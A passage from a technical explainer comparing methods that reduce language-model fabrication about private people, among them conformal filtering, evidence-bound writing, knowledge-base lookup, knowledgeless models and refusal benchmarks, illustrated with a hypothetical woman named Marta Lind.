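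This therefore guarantees that at least 90% of the filtered biographies contain no errors, which is stricter than 90% of claims being true. The guarantee holds no matter how poor the scores are, but poor scores make the filter remove more claims, and an empty biography counts as correct.

Mohri and Hashimoto used the method to raise the share of GPT-4's FActScore answers without errors from 30% to 80%, and they report that it kept most claims. But *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) found that on medical questions, a 90% filter based on Mohri and Hashimoto's frequency score kept only 24% of claims on average. Learning a better combination of four scores raised that to 39%.

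Cherian and colleagues also let the target probability of correctness vary, so that a filtered answer keeps at least 70% of its claims in most cases and comes with its own probability of being correct. An answer about the shingles vaccine lost almost all its claims at a 90% target but kept nearly all of them at 63%. The lower target might be reasonable for a user who will ask a doctor anyway. For a biography of Lind, it would mean accepting a 37% chance of at least one false claim about her.

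### Choosing among whole biographies

Cutting claims out of a text can leave fragments that make no sense. If the filter deletes the claim that Lind had a depressive episode but keeps "to recover", a model has to rewrite the sentence, which can introduce new fabrications. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* by choosing among complete biographies.

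A model first writes several versions. A scorer then gives each claim $c_i$ a confidence $s_i$ on the assumption that all the earlier claims are true. The program multiplies these values and keeps the versions for which

$$\prod_{i=1}^{K} s_i \ge \tau$$

where $K$ is the number of claims. The developer sets $\tau$ with a conformal method that uses checked biographies. The answer "I don't know" always passes and starts with a weight of 0.1, while the sampled versions share the remaining 0.9. If 4 of 20 versions pass, they have a combined weight of 0.9 × 4/20, or 0.18, so the program abstains with probability 0.10/0.28, or 36%. If no version passes, it always abstains.

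Emmenegger and colleagues tested this on 682 subjects from FActScore. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 20 biographies of each subject, GPT-4o scored the claims, and GPT-5.4 checked them against Wikipedia. Both the new method and ordinary conformal filtering met their accuracy targets. When the new method gave an answer, its biographies contained substantially more claims than those from ordinary filtering, and an AI judge's ratings fell less sharply as the targets became stricter.

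The improvement came with more abstentions. When the judge also rated the abstentions, its ratings favored ordinary filtering. The biographies the new method did produce were also slightly more likely to contain an error than the non-empty ones from ordinary filtering. A reader may well prefer a partial answer to none, but an abstention doesn't harm Lind.

Multiplying conditional scores suits causal stories, because a story is true only if every link is true. With a good scorer, the scores for the links in Lind's story would multiply to the 5% calculated earlier, which is below any reasonable threshold. But if a scorer gave each of the three links 0.9 because they fit together well, the product would be 0.73, which might pass.

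### Why the guarantee may not cover private individuals

The conformal guarantee holds on average over people like those in the calibration set. Suppose that set contains 80 well-known people and 20 obscure ones. If 97% of the filtered biographies in the first group are free of errors and 62% in the second, the overall rate is 0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 62%, or 90%. The filter meets a 90% target, but more than a third of the biographies of obscure people still contain an error.

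Cherian and colleagues found such a gap, with filtered answers substantially less likely to be correct when their subjects were probably underrepresented in the training data. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tested another mismatch, using claims written by GPT-4 to calibrate a filter for the much smaller Qwen3-4B. Accuracy could then fall below the target, especially when the target was high.

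Cherian and colleagues offer a partial remedy, a method that can guarantee a rate for each group separately, and *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) offers another by adjusting the filter to each prompt. Both methods learn from checked examples, so to help Lind they would need biographies of private individuals in which somebody had verified every claim. Those people would have to disclose private facts to the checkers, as they would for measuring error rates.

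A developer could instead calibrate for whether the fragments support each claim. Annotators would receive fragments about invented people and mark which claims in a biography the fragments justify. They wouldn't need to know whether the claims are true. The guarantee would then cover unsupported claims, including those that happen to be true.

### Requiring a source passage for each claim

Evidence-bound writing allows a claim only if a passage supports it, however confident the model is. The model attaches a passage to each claim, and a checker tests whether the passage implies the claim. Sharing a subject with the claim isn't enough, so Lind's post about a support group couldn't be cited for a claim about depression. Supplying documents without this check is much less effective, since most of the memoir entries GPT-5.4 wrote with excerpts from Renze's records still failed the audit.

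In *KARLA*, Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026) fine-tuned small Qwen3 models to pause before stating a fact and query a knowledge base, a database of facts such as "Paris – population – 2,047,602". The program inserts the result and the model continues from there, so a reader can trace the inserted facts to their source. On 100 FActScore subjects, the 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 24% to 59%. With an empty knowledge base, the same fine-tuned model scored 34%, so most of the gain came from the facts it retrieved.

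Crespin and colleagues also replaced entries in the knowledge base with false ones to test whether the model would follow its source. KARLA used the false entry 96% of the time. An ordinary model given the same facts in its prompt did so 87% of the time, and only 78% for the most popular subjects, about whom it had memorized the most.

KARLA does worst with people like Lind, because nearly every lookup about them would fail. When the knowledge base has no entry, the model is trained to complete the sentence from parametric memory. The program already marks failed lookups, so a developer could make the program drop the sentence instead.

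### Models with less to remember

A more radical approach is to remove the memory, which requires training a new model. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) replaced the names of people, places and organizations in the pretraining text with numbered placeholders. A sentence about Lind would refer to "person 184", and the number would change between documents, so the model couldn't accumulate facts about her. When someone uses the model, a program masks the names in the prompt and restores them in the answer.

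The table compares an ordinary model with a knowledgeless one. Both have the same architecture and 1.7 billion parameters. The first two rows are for models trained on 20 billion tokens and the last two for models trained on 10 billion.

| Test | Ordinary | Knowledgeless |
|---|---|---|
| Correct from memory (LAMA) | 34% | 4% |
| Correct with a passage supplied (SQuAD) | 50% | 57% |
| Abstained, with retrieved passages (Natural Questions) | 11% | 19% |
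| Unsupported answers, with a search tool (Natural Questions) | 21.5% | 13.2% |

The knowledgeless model recalled very little but used supplied text better and gave fewer unsupported answers. Cohen and colleagues used small models, fine-tuned them for each benchmark, and didn't test biographies.

Masking names would probably do less to prevent unsupported inference. The training text would still include stories in which "person 12" has a breakdown, leaves a job and goes home to recover, so the model could learn the typical story without learning whose it was. Masking could also make mix-ups between people worse. If two pages in a prompt mention different women called Marta Lind, a program that matches names would probably give both the same placeholder.

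### Refusing when the passage isn't enough

Evidence-bound writing works only if the model can tell when its evidence falls short. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested this by taking questions that models could answer from supplied text and introducing flaws. It used 176 kinds of edit in six categories, which the table illustrates with Lind.

| Flaw | An example about Lind |
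|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The pages mention two women called Marta Lind, and the question doesn't specify which |
| Contradiction | Two lists from 2019 place her at different schools |
| Missing information | The question is why she moved, and no page gives a reason |
| False premise | The question is which illness ended her career, but she still teaches |
| Wrong level of detail | The question is which day she moved, and the pages give only a year |
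| Fact and opinion | The question is whether she was a likeable teacher, and the pages give only her job |

Each edit also came in three strengths. Models should still answer after the mildest edits and refuse after the others. A refusal counted as correct only if the model also gave the right reason.

Claude Sonnet 4 did best of more than 30 models on the single-document test, refusing correctly 73% of the time. With several documents, its rate fell to 36%, and DeepSeek-R1 did best, at 47%. On the single-document test, GPT-4o missed only 4% of the refusals it should have made, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it could have answered. Letting Claude reason for longer improved its refusals by less than one percentage point.

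These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. The scores count a refusal only if the model gives the right reason, so they understate the benefit to Lind, who gains from any refusal. Missing information was the easiest flaw for the models, and it matters most to her. But the prompt listed refusal codes, which reminds a model that it may refuse. Pan and colleagues' results for documents that lacked the answer were less encouraging.

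### Keeping the supported part of Lind's biography

When a claim fails a check, a model can say something less specific instead of refusing to answer. Mohri and Hashimoto describe their filter as backing off to less specific statements until what remains is likely to be correct. The following example applies the same idea but tests whether each statement is supported.

| Claims in the draft | What the fragments support |
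|---|---|
| Lind was a teacher | A 2019 staff list includes a Marta Lind among a school's teachers |
| Lind had a depressive episode | In a 2021 post, a Marta Lind thanked a support group |
| Lind moved to another town | A 2022 club newsletter prints the name Marta Lind next to another town |
| She left teaching, the new town was home, she moved to recover, and both of these events followed the illness | Nothing |

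A refusal would remove the two supported claims along with the six unsupported ones, while this version keeps the staff list and the newsletter. Writing "a Marta Lind" also avoids the assumption that the same woman appears in all three places.

The statement about the post is accurate, but a recruiter could still infer an illness from it, and a check for support wouldn't flag this. If the user asked only about Lind's career, the answer should leave the post out.

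### Comparing the methods

Nobody seems to have run all four approaches on the same biographies, and none of these studies measures merged identities directly, so the last two columns of the table are mostly predictions based on how the methods work.

| Approach | Extra cost | Fabrication | Merged identities | Unsupported inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement across samples | Several answers per question | Good if the inventions vary | Misses a mix-up that every sample repeats | Misses a shared stereotype |
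| Probes and familiarity gates | Very low after training | Good for invented names and dates, but with many false alarms | Poor, because the people and events are real | Mostly untested |
| Conformal filtering | A score for each claim and a checked calibration set | Limits errors for people like those in the set | Depends on the score | Depends on the score |
| Evidence-bound writing | A passage and a check for each claim | Good if the model can't fall back on memory | Poor unless the check covers identity | Good if the passage must imply the claim |

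Evidence-bound writing is the best of these methods for Lind because it tests what the fragments support. The others mostly depend on the model's confidence or familiarity, and a common stereotype can make a model confident. Combining two of them may not help much. For example, a conformal filter that uses agreement as its score will still rate nine matching diagnoses out of ten as reliable, even if a stereotype produced them.

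Merged identities need an additional rule. The draft's claim that "she" taught at the school and joined the club also implies that the teacher and the club member are the same person. A checker could require a passage supporting that link, such as a page that gives both the employer and the new town. Lind's fragments contain no such link, so the answer would have to describe the teacher and the club member separately. The same rule would have blocked the false conviction that Google's AI Mode attributed to the German doctor, unless some page had wrongly identified him as the other professor.

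The checker is usually a language model too, and it may accept a mention of a support group as evidence of depression for the same reason the writing model did. A developer can test for this by giving the checker the same claim with a post about a support group for parents of twins. If it still accepts the diagnosis, requiring a supporting passage has only attached a citation to a claim based on a stereotype.
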